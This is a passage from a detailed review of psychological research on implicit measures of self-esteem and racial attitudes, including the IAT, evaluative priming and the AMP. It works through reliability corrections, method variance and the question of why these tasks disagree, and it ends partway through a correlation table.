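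*Are Implicit Self-Esteem Measures Valid for Assessing Individual and Cultural Differences?* (Falk, Heine and colleagues, 2015) reports data from 406 students tested online (107 Euro-Canadians, 187 Asian-Canadians and 112 Japanese). They completed eight implicit tasks, including three kinds of IAT, evaluative priming and the AMP. The average correlation among the seven explicit measures was .49, .50 and .41 in the three groups, respectively. Among the implicit measures, it was .005, .002 and −.02.

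One pair of scores, an example of method variance, pulled those averages down. The go/no-go task gave one score for linking the self with pleasant words and another for linking it with unpleasant words. Someone with high self-esteem should do well on the first and poorly on the second, but people who did well on one also did well on the other, with correlations of about .8 in all three groups, presumably because some people are better at the task. Without this pair, the averages are still no higher than about .04.

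The implicit measures also predicted little else. Falk and colleagues used 13 criteria, including ratings of the students' self-esteem by their friends, memories of their parents' care, and recent moods. Explicit measures correlated with these at .20 to .29 on average, and implicit ones at .02 to .04. No implicit task did clearly better than the others in all three groups.

Buhrmester, Blanton and Swann (2011), in *Implicit Self-Esteem*, reviewed the published research on the two most popular measures, the IAT and the initials task (often called the Name-Letter Test). They found no strong or consistent evidence that either one measures self-esteem. In their view, the IAT is better understood as a measure of general positive or negative feeling, and the initials task as a measure of "implicit egotism", a liking for things connected with oneself.

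### Several attitudes or none

Rudolph and colleagues describe two ways to interpret the lack of agreement. Implicit self-esteem may exist but consist of several different things, or it may not exist. A less drastic version of the second interpretation is that people have implicit self-esteem but these tasks don't measure it.

Mahzarin Banaji, one of the psychologists who developed the revised IAT score, defended the first view in 1999, urging researchers to stop assuming that measures of the same construct must correlate. Bosson and colleagues replied that if the tasks measure unrelated components, researchers should not call them all measures of "implicit self-esteem". This seems right. Self-liking and self-competence are also different components of self-esteem, but questionnaires on the two correlated at .79. That correlation gives some reason to speak of a general attitude, and there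 is no such reason when components don't correlate at all.

If implicit self-esteem has many parts, a task aimed at one part might work better. Falk and colleagues tested this with 582 American adults, who took the IAT, the single-category IAT and the initials task. For one group, words such as "capable" and "clumsy" replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the two IATs. Another group first wrote for five minutes about how they felt about themselves at work or school. The average correlation among the three tasks was .04 in both groups and .10 in a control group. The two IATs correlated at .28 to .33, perhaps because they share a procedure, but neither had a meaningful positive correlation with the initials task. Focusing on one part of the self didn't help the tasks predict other criteria either. The changes may have been too slight to work, though Falk and colleagues argue that a sample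 this large should have shown at least a trend.

Hoorens considers low correlations among indirect measures "hardly informative" until researchers know which aspects of self-esteem each one assesses. No measure is established enough to be the standard for the rest, so a low correlation doesn't show which of two tasks is faulty. But if low correlations aren't evidence against the tasks, researchers need other evidence that the tasks measure self-esteem.

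Defenders offer two kinds of evidence. One is that on most of the tasks, the average person favours the self. Rudolph and colleagues found this bias on every implicit measure they used. But in the data from Bosson and colleagues, only four of the seven tasks showed a positive bias, while the two priming tasks showed none and the Stroop task showed a small negative one. More importantly, tests can give similar averages and still rank people differently, as they did in Bar-Anan and Nosek's self-esteem data. Hoorens, who is sympathetic to the initials task, agrees that a strong average preference doesn't show that differences between people are meaningful.

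Some implicit scores also predict things that self-esteem should predict. Conner and Barrett (2005) had people record their feelings on a computer during daily life, and found that self-esteem IATs strongly predicted negative feelings. Explicit attitudes toward the self generally did not account for this. Hoorens notes that even the meta-analysis by Buhrmester and colleagues linked a stronger preference for one's initials to fewer uncontrollable negative thoughts about the self. These findings suggest that the tasks measure something real, but it may not be self-esteem. We would also expect the IAT to predict negative feelings if it measured general feeling, as Buhrmester and colleagues propose.

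Some of the best-known correlates of implicit self-esteem have not replicated. Bosson and Swann reported in 1998 that narcissism was highest among people with high explicit and low implicit self-esteem. Falk and colleagues looked for this pattern with every implicit measure in all three of their student groups and never found it. They also note that the effect disappeared or became very weak when other researchers included unpublished data.

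Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker could not agree on a conclusion, so each wrote their own. Pennebaker worried that the study of implicit self-esteem might be "a boondoggle". Swann thought that if implicit measures worked only when taken after explicit ones, using the explicit ones alone might be more efficient, but he still wanted researchers to keep looking for a valid implicit measure. Bosson was more hopeful and compared the tasks to the Thematic Apperception Test, an older indirect measure of personality that became much more useful after researchers improved its scoring.

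Fifteen years later, Falk and colleagues had seen no such improvement. They suggest that attitudes toward the self may be unusual. People mostly direct their attention outward, so they may rarely form automatic associations about themselves as they do about other people and things. If so, the disagreement may be specific to self-esteem, and indirect measures of other attitudes could still agree.

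## Racial attitudes: what correcting for measurement error changes

Early studies of other attitudes found correlations between indirect measures that were almost as weak as those for self-esteem. One study of attitudes toward smoking found an average correlation of .06 between the IAT and evaluative priming, and Russell Fazio, who helped develop the priming measure of racial attitudes, found a correlation of .05 for race. A third study found a correlation of .27 between evaluative priming and a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Some psychologists concluded that the new tasks did not measure attitudes accurately. In *Implicit Attitude Measures*, Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001) thought this conclusion was premature because measurement error could have hidden a much stronger relationship. To estimate this error, they gave the same students every task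 four times.

### Four sessions with the same students

Ninety-three students at Ohio State University came to four sessions two weeks apart. At each session they took three indirect measures of racial attitudes in random order and completed a questionnaire before or after them. All three tasks used the same 12 faces and the same list of good and bad words.

The first task was an ordinary race IAT, scored in milliseconds. The second was a speeded IAT, in which students had to respond between 225 and 675 milliseconds after each item appeared. People make many mistakes under this deadline, so the score is the difference in accuracy between the two pairings. The third was speeded evaluative priming. Students saw a Black or White face for 200 milliseconds, a blank screen for 100 milliseconds, and then a word that they had to judge as good or bad within 600 milliseconds. This score is also a difference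 in accuracy. The questionnaire was the Modern Racism Scale, on which people rate their agreement with statements about Black Americans.

On average, students' responses favoured White people on all three tasks. In the ordinary IAT, students took 613 milliseconds to respond when White faces shared a key with good words and 744 when they shared one with bad words. Between the corresponding conditions, accuracy fell from 83% to 76% in the speeded IAT and from 76% to 71% in priming. On the questionnaire, most students rejected prejudiced statements.

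The tasks agreed much less on how individual students ranked, with correlations between different indirect measures averaging .19. But results on the same measure also varied between sessions, with correlations averaging only .27. Internal consistency was better, at .78 for the IAT, .63 for the speeded IAT and .64 for priming. The researchers calculated an overall figure of .69.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated a latent variable for each measure from its scores in the four sessions. The correlations among these latent variables averaged .63. The researchers concluded that the measures were "robustly correlated" once an appropriate analysis had removed measurement error.

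### Where the large correction comes from

The paper's abstract describes this as a correction for inconsistency among the items within each measure, but that inconsistency is too small to explain the result. When two tests are equally reliable, correcting for attenuation means dividing the observed correlation by their reliability. With the average internal consistency, the corrected correlation is .19 / .69, or about .28. With the average retest correlation, it is .19 / .27, or about .70, which is close to the model's .63.

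The model behaves like the second calculation because each latent variable contains only what a student's four scores have in common. If a student had a high IAT score in the first session and a low one in the third, the model treats the difference as error, even if all parts of the test gave the same result within each session. The same calculation for each pair of measures, using the published correlations, gives the following results.

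| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected with internal consistency | Corrected with retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT and speeded IAT | .24 | .35 | .89 |
| IAT and speeded priming | .19 | .26 | .66 |
| Speeded IAT and speeded priming | .12 | .19 | .51 |

A separate analysis in the paper estimated that the permanent share of the consistent variation within a session was .46 for the IAT, .36 for the speeded IAT and .68 for priming. More than half of the consistent variation in each IAT was therefore temporary. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless call the measures "quite stable" and emphasise the square roots of these shares (.68, .60 and .83). Each square root is the correlation between the permanent part and the error-free score from one session. Error-free scores from two sessions would be expected to correlate at the share itself, which is lower.

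The choice between these corrections again depends on whether a shift in scores between sessions counts as error. It does if the aim is to measure a person's lasting preference for White or Black people. A news report that changes someone's score for a day is then a source of error, just as a lapse of attention is.

If the attitude changes from week to week, the retest correlation is the wrong estimate of reliability to use in the correction. Same-day readings from two good outdoor thermometers will correlate almost perfectly, but readings taken weeks apart may correlate at only .30. Dividing the first correlation by the second would give an impossible value above 3. The retest correlation is low because the temperature changed, not because the thermometers are unreliable. Similarly, if attitudes fluctuate, dividing by .27 would exaggerate how well two tasks agree about a person's attitude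 at a particular moment.

Whichever correction is right, a researcher who gives each task once should still expect a correlation of about .19. Giving each task four times and averaging the scores, as Cunningham and colleagues could have done, would raise the correlation between two tasks to about .41. That is still well below .63, and it takes four sessions per person.

### Did the students' attitudes change?

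The study allows a partial test of whether attitudes really fluctuated. If a student felt more favourable toward Black people in the third session than in the others, their scores on all three tasks should have been more favourable that day. Two different tasks should therefore correlate more highly when they come from the same session. In the published data, the average correlation between different indirect measures is only slightly higher within a session (.20) than across sessions (.18).

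This gap is far smaller than we would expect if attitudes were fluctuating. About 69% of the variation in scores was consistent within a session, but only 27% lasted from one session to another, so 42% was consistent only within a session. If all of that 42% had come from changes in an attitude that the three tasks share, the correlations within a session would have been about .42 higher than those across sessions, rather than .02 higher. Replication Index's *Reexamining Cunningham, Preacher, and Banaji’s Multi-Method Model of Racism Measures* (2017), a blog post that refits the published correlations, also finds no significant session-specific variation shared across tasks, but cautions that the study may have been too small to detect it.

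Most of the temporary variation must therefore come from something that affects one task on one day. One possible source is the order of the two pairings, which affected scores in the first IAT experiment. In a later study of 101 students, the average race IAT score was .71 with one order and .33 with the other. Order affects the whole test, so it can make a student's responses look consistent within a session. If the order is different next time, the score will change even though the attitude has not. A student might also respond cautiously in one task and hastily in another.

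These influences are a nuisance whether or not attitudes are stable, which is a good but not conclusive reason to prefer the larger correction. If people construct evaluations on the spot, each task might bring something different to mind, even within the same half hour. The correlations would then look much the same, but it would be misleading to describe the variation as error.

Later work with more people has not resolved the question. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) analysed six datasets in which 2,036 people in total took a race IAT twice, at intervals from a few minutes to two years. They used the pattern of correct and incorrect responses to estimate several processes that contribute to performance, rather than computing one score per person. These processes include the tendency for an association, such as that between White people and "good", to drive the response, and the ability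 to work out which key is correct.

Elder and colleagues also simulated data to find out how accurately a single test could estimate each process. A process that changes between tests is probably a temporary state if it is measured well, but poor measurement can make a stable process appear to change. The processes related to accuracy were fairly stable and adequately measured. The associations had poor stability and only modest reliability, so the researchers conclude that these associations either depend on context or are stable but noisily measured.

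The stability of accuracy is more worrying for the correction. A correction based on retesting keeps all stable differences in IAT performance, and some of these may have little to do with race.

### Cognitive skill and the scoring of the IAT

Correcting for unreliability also enlarges any method variance two tests share. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, using retest correlations to correct the correlation between the two IATs multiplies it by about 3.6. If a shared skill contributed only .10 to the observed correlation of .24, it would contribute about .37 to the corrected correlation of .89. Two of the three indirect measures were IATs, which required students to switch constantly between sorting faces and sorting words, and then to learn a new key arrangement.

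In 2002, McFarland and Crouch reported evidence that such a skill affects IAT scores. They gave students a race IAT and a "delicious" IAT, in which they sorted foods such as chocolate and liver together with happy and unhappy words. Scores on the two tests correlated at .39 in one sample and .50 in another, although there is no obvious reason why people who strongly associate tasty food with happiness should also favour White people. Students who responded slowly also had higher scores on both tests. McFarland and Crouch suggested that some people find it harder to sort mismatched categories, whatever the categories are.

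The revised IAT score, *D*, adjusts for speed by dividing the difference between a person's average response times in the two conditions by the standard deviation of all their response times across both. Suppose one person averages 600 milliseconds in the easy condition and 750 in the hard one, with a standard deviation of 250. Another takes twice as long on every response, so the averages are 1,200 and 1,500 and the standard deviation is 500. The difference in milliseconds is twice as large for the slower person, but both have a *D* score of .60.

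In data from thousands of website visitors, scores from the older methods correlated with average response time at .16 to .30. Greenwald and colleagues brought this correlation close to zero with *D*. They also found that the older methods had slightly higher internal consistency on the same trials, perhaps because a slow person is slow in every part of the test.

However, the skill may involve more than speed. Cai, Sriram and colleagues, including McFarland, rescored the earlier data in *The Implicit Association Test’s D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound* (2004). The *D* scores no longer correlated significantly with response time, but the correlation between the race and delicious IATs fell only from .39 to .38 in one sample and stayed at .50 in the other. In a new sample of 101 students, though, the correlation fell from .35 to .17 and was no longer statistically significant.

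Cai and colleagues think the new result makes it plausible that something unusual about the earlier samples was responsible. The results may be less contradictory than they seem, because a correlation between .13 and .35 would fit both. The 95% confidence interval for .17 runs from about −.03 to .35, and the interval for .38, from a sample of fewer than 60, runs from about .13 to .58. Cai and colleagues also suggest that *D* removes the effect of slow responding but not of a separate difficulty in suppressing the response that comes naturally. This difficulty may be especially important when people must pair "delicious" with "unhappy".

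Cunningham and colleagues could not have used *D*, which came two years later. They scored the ordinary IAT in milliseconds and the speeded one by accuracy, so slow responding would not automatically raise both scores. But a student who struggled with mismatched pairings could have been slow on one test and made mistakes on the other. Without a control test like the delicious IAT, we can't tell how much this contributed to the agreement between the two tests. Chequer and Quinn (2021) estimate that, on average, just over half of the variance in IAT scores comes from random error, nearly 30% from the method and less than 20% from the trait. For two IATs with that breakdown, the method would contribute more to the correlation than the attitude does, which suggests that its contribution here could be large.

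### One latent attitude or several

The correlations between priming and the two IATs are better evidence of a common attitude than the correlation between the IATs, because priming doesn't require people to sort faces and words with shared keys. The speeded IAT and priming both use a deadline and an accuracy score, yet they correlate less than any other pair, so those features probably didn't create much agreement. Using the same faces may have created some agreement, if students liked or disliked particular faces.

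But with 93 students, the corrected correlations are very uncertain. For the IAT and priming, a rough 95% confidence interval around the corrected value of .66 runs from .36 to .92, so the true relationship could be modest or very strong. This interval also ignores any uncertainty in the retest correlations. The earlier correlations near zero are not surprising, because if the expected correlation between single tests is .19, a study of this size will quite often produce one near .05.

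Cunningham and colleagues went further and argued that all three measures reflect a single implicit attitude. They added a general factor to account for the correlations among the three latent variables, and the model fitted well, with an average loading of .79. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single factor has three loadings to adjust, which is enough to reproduce most sets of three positive correlations exactly. Adding the factor could worsen the fit mainly by misrepresenting how the three measures relate to the questionnaire. Including a fourth type of indirect measure would have made the test much stricter. Olson and Fazio later offered a rival account, in which the IAT makes people categorise faces by race while priming leaves them free to react to each face as an individual.

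The general factor correlated at .45 with the Modern Racism Scale. This was significantly lower than the correlations among the indirect measures, and Cunningham and colleagues took it as support for a distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes. They reported the same distinction in an unpublished study with several measures of each kind. But the 2001 study had only one explicit measure, so the unusual features of that questionnaire can't be separated from explicit attitudes in general. Mathematically, the correlation of .45 is the same as the questionnaire having a loading of .45 on one general racial attitude.

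Replication Index's *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures* (2019) argues for that simpler interpretation. In its model, one attitude affects all four measures, and some variance is specific to particular methods. The final version fits the published data about as well as the original model. A single ordinary IAT had an average loading of .47 on the attitude, so the attitude accounted for about 22% of its variance. The average loadings were .51 for the speeded IAT, .40 for the questionnaire and .29 for priming. The data can be explained without a separate implicit attitude, though they don't rule one out.

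A much larger study has since found even less in common between priming and the IAT. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,114 White Americans with an ordinary IAT, a single-category IAT, the AMP, evaluative priming and several self-reports. Its model also combined the indirect measures into one implicit factor, but priming loaded only about .08 on that factor and the AMP about .25 (Replication Index, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, 2025). The factor therefore consists largely of what the two IATs share. The speeded priming task in the 2001 study may have been a better measure than this one, but the difference between .29 and .08 gives little reason to expect that the 2001 study's high corrected correlations would hold up in a large sample.

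Shared method variance also remains a problem. The model reproduced in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* (Feraco, 2025) allows two pairs of self-reports to share variance beyond the explicit attitude, but doesn't allow the two IATs to share variance beyond the implicit attitude. The published model puts the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at .41. When Replication Index instead assumed that the IAT and the AMP were equally valid, the estimate rose to about .74, with a confidence interval from .56 to .92. Both analyses use the same people and scores and correct for random error, so the difference comes from their assumptions about the two IATs.

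## Priming and the IAT: how the task decides which attitude is measured

The largest study of racial attitudes indicates that evaluative priming and the IAT have little in common. The reason may be that people think about race differently in the two tasks. In a race IAT, they have to sort every face or name as Black or White. In priming, they only have to judge adjectives, which they can do without noticing the race of the face that came before. Olson and Fazio (2003) tested this idea in *Relations Between Implicit Measures of Prejudice* by making some people notice race during the priming task.

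They already had reason to think noise was not the whole problem. In four earlier studies in their laboratory, with more than 300 people overall, the two tests had correlated at between −.13 and .05. The tests also gave different impressions of how common prejudice was. Priming scores were negative towards Black people for 50 to 60% of White students, and IAT scores for 70 to 90%.

### Memorising faces or counting them by race

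One hundred White undergraduates took part, and the researchers dropped eight who made too many errors. After the usual baseline trials, the students watched a series of Black, White, Asian and Latino faces. One group memorised the faces for a recognition test, the usual cover task for this measure. The other group kept a mental tally of the number of faces of each race.

Both groups kept memorising or tallying during the priming task, which used the same timing as Fazio and colleagues' original version. The score came from 16 Black and 16 White faces, each shown with two positive and two negative adjectives. The students then went to another part of the laboratory and took an IAT with Black and White names, which they thought was a separate experiment. In the table, anyone with a score below zero counts as appearing prejudiced.

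| Test | Average score | Share who appeared prejudiced |
|---|---|---|
| Priming while memorising faces | 0.00 | 52% |
| Priming while tallying by race | −0.19 | 74% |
| IAT | 79.6 milliseconds | 79% |

To see whether the tests agreed about individuals, Olson and Fazio used priming scores to predict IAT scores. The standardised coefficient, β, can be read here much like a correlation. Low priming scores and high IAT scores both indicate negativity towards Black people, so β should be negative if the tests agree. It was −.28 among the 43 students who tallied, which was barely statistically significant. Among the 49 who memorised, it was positive (.18) and not significant.

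Olson and Fazio concluded that priming normally measures reactions to individual faces (exemplars), while the IAT measures reactions to the categories "Black" and "White". In a priming task, a student who sees a smiling young woman may react to her smile, age or sex rather than her race. Someone could dislike a category and still like most of the members they see, so both tests could be valid and still disagree. Olson and Fazio think this is possible because American media often portray Black people negatively as a group but portray individual Black celebrities positively. They also suggest that the students in Cunningham and colleagues' study were already thinking about race, because they had answered questionnaires on prejudice and saw only Black and White faces.

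### Einstein as a foreigner

An experiment with 28 British sixth-form students supports the claim about the IAT. In *A Structural and Process Analysis of the Implicit Association Test*, De Houwer (2001) points out that the two keys get their meaning only from the instructions. If people press the left key for positive words, they associate that key with "positive" while the instructions apply. A name that calls up a positive evaluation should then draw them towards the left key. But a name like Albert Einstein could draw British students towards either key, depending on whether they react to Einstein or to the category "foreign".

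Ordinary IATs can't separate these possibilities, because nearly all the flowers are pleasant and nearly all the insects are unpleasant. De Houwer therefore used British and foreign names, with liked and disliked people in both categories. The liked British names included Princess Diana, and the disliked ones were Margaret Thatcher and two murderers. The liked foreigners were Einstein, Gandhi and Brad Pitt, and the disliked ones were Hitler, Pinochet and Saddam Hussein. The students' own ratings confirmed these choices, averaging 45 for the liked foreigners and −54 for the disliked British people on a scale from −100 to 100.

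The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Names | "British" shares a key with positive words | "Foreign" shares a key with positive words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked British | 741 | 856 | 115 |
| Disliked British | 730 | 903 | 173 |
| Liked foreign | 713 | 857 | 144 |
| Disliked foreign | 776 | 833 | 57 |

Students sorted Einstein, Gandhi and Pitt 144 milliseconds faster when foreign names shared a key with negative words, although they liked all three. They also sorted the murderers and Thatcher faster when British names shared a key with positive words. If reactions to individuals had mattered, students should have been fastest with these key pairings when sorting liked British and disliked foreign names. They were slightly slower on those names, but not significantly. De Houwer predicted that priming would give the opposite result for a name like Gandhi, speeding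 up responses to positive words, but did not test this.

However, the individual word sometimes affects responses too. When De Houwer included the practice trials, students made fewer errors on names whose likeability matched the key (5% against 8%). In a second experiment, the categories were "person" and "animal", which people like about equally. Responses were 81 milliseconds faster when the individual word matched the key, so people sorted "friend" and "liar" at different speeds even though both are persons.

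Other researchers have changed IAT scores greatly by choosing different examples for each category. Bluemke and Friese (2006), in *Do features of stimuli influence IAT effects?*, describe a race IAT by Mitchell, Nosek and Banaji that used the names of famous people. The preference for White people was 1.68 standard deviations when the White people were liked and the Black people disliked, but 0.23 when the Black people were liked and the White people disliked. Govan and Williams reversed the usual preference for flowers over insects by using unpleasant plants such as poison ivy and pleasant insects such as butterflies. Bluemke and Friese gave 484 West Germans one of seven versions of an IAT on East and West Germany, and found that the choice of words and names could strengthen or weaken the effect.

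These results may be compatible with De Houwer's. Each of his categories included both liked and disliked people, so the names gave students little reason to think of the category differently. If all the Black names belong to admired people, participants may temporarily take "Black" to mean people like those named, which is roughly how Govan and Williams explain their findings. The IAT would still measure a reaction to the category, but the examples would affect how participants understand it. Bluemke and Friese prefer the explanation that a liked name is easier to sort with the key used for positive words. If they are right, IAT scores also reflect reactions to individuals.

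There is also evidence that priming reflects attitudes toward groups, not only individuals. In six studies with 11,572 American adults, Navon and Bar-Anan (*The Effects of Group Affiliation Versus Individuating Information on Direct and Indirect Measures*) had people read about how two individuals behaved. One belonged to a group that most people like and the other to a group that most people dislike, and the descriptions made one look better than the other. Relative to this personal information, group membership influenced both the IAT and evaluative priming more than it influenced what people said about the individuals. Priming may still be less sensitive to groups than the IAT, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

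### Could unreliability explain the result?

The weakest point in Olson and Fazio's experiment is the reliability of the priming scores. They scored the first and second halves of each test separately, and the two scores correlated at .53 for the IAT and .39 for priming with tallying. For priming with memorising the correlation was only .04, so a student's score in the first half barely predicted their score in the second.

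A full test is more reliable than half of one, so the correlation between halves, *r*, is usually adjusted to 2*r* / (1 + *r*). This gives reliabilities of about .69 for the IAT, .56 for the tallying version and .08 for the memorising version. The highest correlation to expect with the IAT is therefore √(.56 × .69) = .62 for the tallying version and √(.08 × .69) = .23 for the memorising version.

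Noise alone could have produced the missing correlation in the memorising version. Suppose the two versions measure the same attitude and differ only in noise. Corrected for noise, the tallying correlation is .28 / .62, or about .45. If the true correlation is also .45 in the memorising version, the expected observed correlation is .45 × .23, or about .10. A study of 49 people would detect a correlation that small only about one time in ten. In Olson and Fazio's scoring, it would appear as a β of −.10. The 95% confidence interval around the observed .18 runs from about −.11 to .44, which just includes that value.

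Olson and Fazio found a significant difference between the two coefficients, but only because the memorising coefficient was .18. If it had been zero, as we would expect from pure noise, the difference would not have been significant with this many students. Nobody has suggested that people who react favourably to Black faces in a priming task really tend to be more negative on the IAT, so the positive sign is probably due to chance. Without it, there is little evidence that tallying changed the agreement between the tests.

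Olson and Fazio reply that the low reliability is partly a result of how people see the faces. A student who doesn't spontaneously notice race may react to attractiveness on one trial and to sex on another. Because the score compares Black faces with White ones, this student's score will be close to random. A student who does notice race should produce a consistent score. Earlier research had found that people with extreme scores categorise others by race more, so Olson and Fazio looked at the 15 students with the largest scores in either direction on the memorising version. Among these 15, the correlation between the halves rose from .04 to .46.

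This rise isn't good evidence, because selecting extreme scorers would produce it anyway. A student is unlikely to get an extreme total unless both halves lean the same way. If nobody had a consistent score, and the two halves were just unrelated random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, picking the 15 most extreme totals out of 49 would give an expected correlation of about .44, almost the same as the observed .46.

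The explanation could still be true, but it would also make it harder to say that the memorising version measures reactions to individual faces. Each face appeared four times, presumably once in each of the four blocks, so both halves of the test contained the same faces. Someone who liked these particular Black faces more than these White ones should have shown a similar preference in both halves. Such a preference might be small after averaging over 16 faces of each race, but a correlation of .04 between the halves is no evidence of it.

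Olson and Fazio also argue that priming scores can't be mere noise, since they have predicted behaviour in other studies. This suggests that the task was more reliable in those studies than in this one. Bar-Anan and Nosek's average internal consistency of .57 for evaluative priming supports this too. But the scores of the 49 students in this study were still too inconsistent to show whether the task and the IAT measure different attitudes.

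The change in the average is much stronger evidence. Random error would not push scores in one direction, yet the average fell from 0.00 to −0.19, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Getting people to attend to race therefore made their automatic reactions to the same faces more negative. The 52% figure is harder to interpret, because random scores around zero would also make about half of the students appear prejudiced.

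### Same primes, different judgments

Two priming tasks can also differ in the judgment people make about the word after the prime. Fazio and colleagues asked whether the word was good or bad, and their priming scores did not correlate with the Modern Racism Scale. Bernd Wittenbrink, Charles Judd and Bernadette Park asked whether a string of letters was a real word, and found a correlation of .40. The two procedures differed in several other ways, so in *Evaluative versus Conceptual Judgments in Automatic Stereotyping and Prejudice* (2001), Wittenbrink, Judd and Park changed only the judgment.

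The study had 150 students, none of them African American. A prime ("BLACK", "WHITE" or a neutral one) appeared for 15 milliseconds before a row of X's covered it. In a pretest, people trying to read the primes failed in all 480 attempts. After the prime, students saw a word or a meaningless string of letters. Some of the words fitted a stereotype of Black Americans ("athletic", "lazy") or White Americans ("educated", "greedy"), and others were just positive or negative ("delightful", "horrible"). Half of the students decided whether each item was a word, and the other half decided whether it made them think of something good or bad.

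When students judged whether an item was a word, the prime "BLACK" sped up responses to negative stereotypes of Black Americans by about 20 milliseconds, and "WHITE" sped up responses to positive stereotypes of White Americans by about 17. The primes had no reliable effect on any other kind of word. When students judged whether a word was good or bad, "BLACK" sped up responses to all three kinds of negative word, and "WHITE" to all three kinds of positive word. The primes were invisible and identical in both tasks, but their effects depended on which judgment the students were making. Wittenbrink and colleagues suggest that judging whether an item is a word brings out beliefs about a group, while judging whether it is good or bad brings out feelings.

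The correlations with questionnaires fit this interpretation, though less firmly. When students had judged whether items were words, a priming score based on stereotypes correlated at .40 with the Modern Racism Scale, which asks about beliefs. The correlation was .18 when they had judged whether items were good or bad. A score based on positive and negative words in general showed the opposite pattern with a feeling thermometer, on which students rated their warmth towards each group. That correlation was .07 after the word judgment and .29 after the good-or-bad judgment.

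Wittenbrink and colleagues did not test whether these correlations differed. With 77 students in one group and 73 in the other, the difference between .40 and .18 is not significant, and neither is the difference between .07 and .29. The .29 was also the only significant correlation of the 12 they calculated for the good-or-bad group. There is stronger evidence that the judgment changes average responses, since that difference was significant for words outside the stereotypes.

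Because both groups saw category labels as primes, the distinction between categories and individuals can't explain these results. A task can apparently also influence whether people's beliefs or their feelings affect the score. If so, the IAT and priming could disagree even when both make people think about race.

### Making two tests alike

Payne and colleagues wanted to know why indirect measures disagree with self-reports, so they asked how much agreement would rise if the two tests had the same structure. On a questionnaire, people might judge whether racial integration has benefited the country, while in an indirect task they see a face for a tenth of a second. These tests differ in whether people are asked for their attitude, but also in the stimuli, the judgment and the response scale. Payne and colleagues call similarity in the last three respects structural fit.

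To make the direct and indirect tests match, they wrote new instructions for the AMP. In the usual indirect version, students rated the Chinese pictograph and tried to ignore the photograph shown before it. In the direct version, students saw the same sequence and used the same four-point scale, but rated the photograph and tried to ignore the pictograph. The 75 students in the first study also filled in two questionnaires on racial attitudes.

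The direct and indirect ratings correlated at .64. The indirect ratings correlated with the questionnaires at only .25 and .24, which is typical of research on racial attitudes. The direct ratings correlated with the questionnaires about as weakly, at .25 and .26, even though both are self-reports. Unreliability can't explain these low correlations, because the reliabilities were between .69 and .90. Asking people how they feel about photographs of individuals seems to be very different from asking what they think about racial policy.

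A second study, with 48 students, compared faces with group labels such as "African Americans" inside the same task. Because the rest of the procedure was the same, this tests the distinction between individuals and categories more directly than comparing priming with the IAT does. Indirect measures of reactions to faces and to labels correlated at .50, or about .65 after correction for unreliability. The direct measures correlated at .39, or about .51 after correction. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval around the .50 runs from about .25 to .69. Reactions to faces and to labels therefore seem to overlap considerably but not completely, and the gap is at least as large when people report their feelings openly.

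Campbell and Fiske warned that similar procedures can also raise a correlation artificially. Payne and colleagues checked for this with a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which 63 students gave direct and indirect ratings of Black and White faces and of beer and water. The same-attitude correlations were .44 for race and .41 for drinks. The four correlations between different attitudes ranged from −.20 to .03, so using the same procedure did not by itself make scores correlate.

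But some students in the indirect task may have ignored the instructions and rated the photograph, and the matrix can't reveal whether they did. Their direct and indirect scores would then correlate within each topic, race or drinks, but not across topics, which is the pattern Payne and colleagues found. They tried to rule this out in a fourth study by telling some of the 71 students to guard against racial bias and others to be honest even if their views were not "politically correct". If students couldn't control their indirect scores, pressure to avoid bias should change only the direct ratings, so the two should agree less. The correlation was .31 among students told to guard against bias and .71 among those told to be honest.

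That result has not held up well. An Italian replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, then repeated the study with 1,103 students at eight universities. In the United States, the correlation was higher under high pressure (.58) than under low pressure (.47), and in Italy pressure made no reliable difference. This large study therefore does not support the claim that students could control one set of ratings and not the other. Ebersole and colleagues speculate that Americans had come to react differently to such instructions by 2016, ten years after the original study.

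The matched ratings still agreed well, as Payne and colleagues had predicted. But Ebersole and colleagues did not include the questionnaires, so they could not check whether matched tests agree more than unmatched ones.

Matching two tests also makes their correlation more a measure of reliability and less a measure of convergent validity, in Campbell and Fiske's terms. A correlation of .64 between ratings of the same faces on the same scale is less impressive than a correlation of .64 between two very different methods. Matching is most useful for finding out which difference between two tests lowers their agreement, because researchers can change one feature at a time.

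Researchers can't fully match priming and the IAT, because each score depends on the structure of its task. Olson and Fazio matched one feature by having people attend to race in both tasks. Even then, the corrected correlation was only about .45. The observed correlation was .28, and with 43 students its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to .54.

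## Seven indirect measures of three attitudes, and the dispute over what they share

Most of the experiments on priming and the IAT concerned race, and many had fewer than 100 participants. Bar-Anan and Nosek compared seven indirect measures on a much larger scale, for attitudes to race, politics and the self. Between November 2007 and May 2008, 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit, a public research website, completed at least one measure. There were too many measures for each person to take them all, so each 15-minute session consisted of two long measures and two short ones, chosen at random. Some people came back for more sessions. The correlation between any two measures is based on the people who took both, between 278 and 558 of them.

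Three of the seven tasks were the IAT, evaluative priming and the AMP. In the other four, as in the IAT, people sort items into named categories:

- In the brief IAT, people press one key for items from two named categories, such as Democrats and good words, and the other key for everything else.
- The go/no-go association task is the one from the self-esteem research, but Bar-Anan and Nosek scored it mainly by speed instead of accuracy.
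- In the single-target IAT, only one group appears at a time. Democrats, for example, share a key with good words in one block and with bad words in the next, and then Republicans do the same.
- In the sorting paired features task, two items appear together, such as a politician and a good word. People assign the pair to one of four corners of the screen, each of which stands for one combination of categories.

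For each attitude, all seven tasks used the same photographs or words, so disagreements between tasks can't be due to showing different people. For politics, the tasks used photographs of ten politicians, including Barack Obama and George W. Bush. For race, they used photographs of 12 people from professional basketball, and for the self, they used words such as "me" and "they".

### How far the tasks agreed on each topic

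The table gives some of the correlations.

| Pair of tasks | Politics | Race | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT and brief IAT | .65 | .49 | .37 |
| IAT and go/no-go task | .70 | .48 | .29 |
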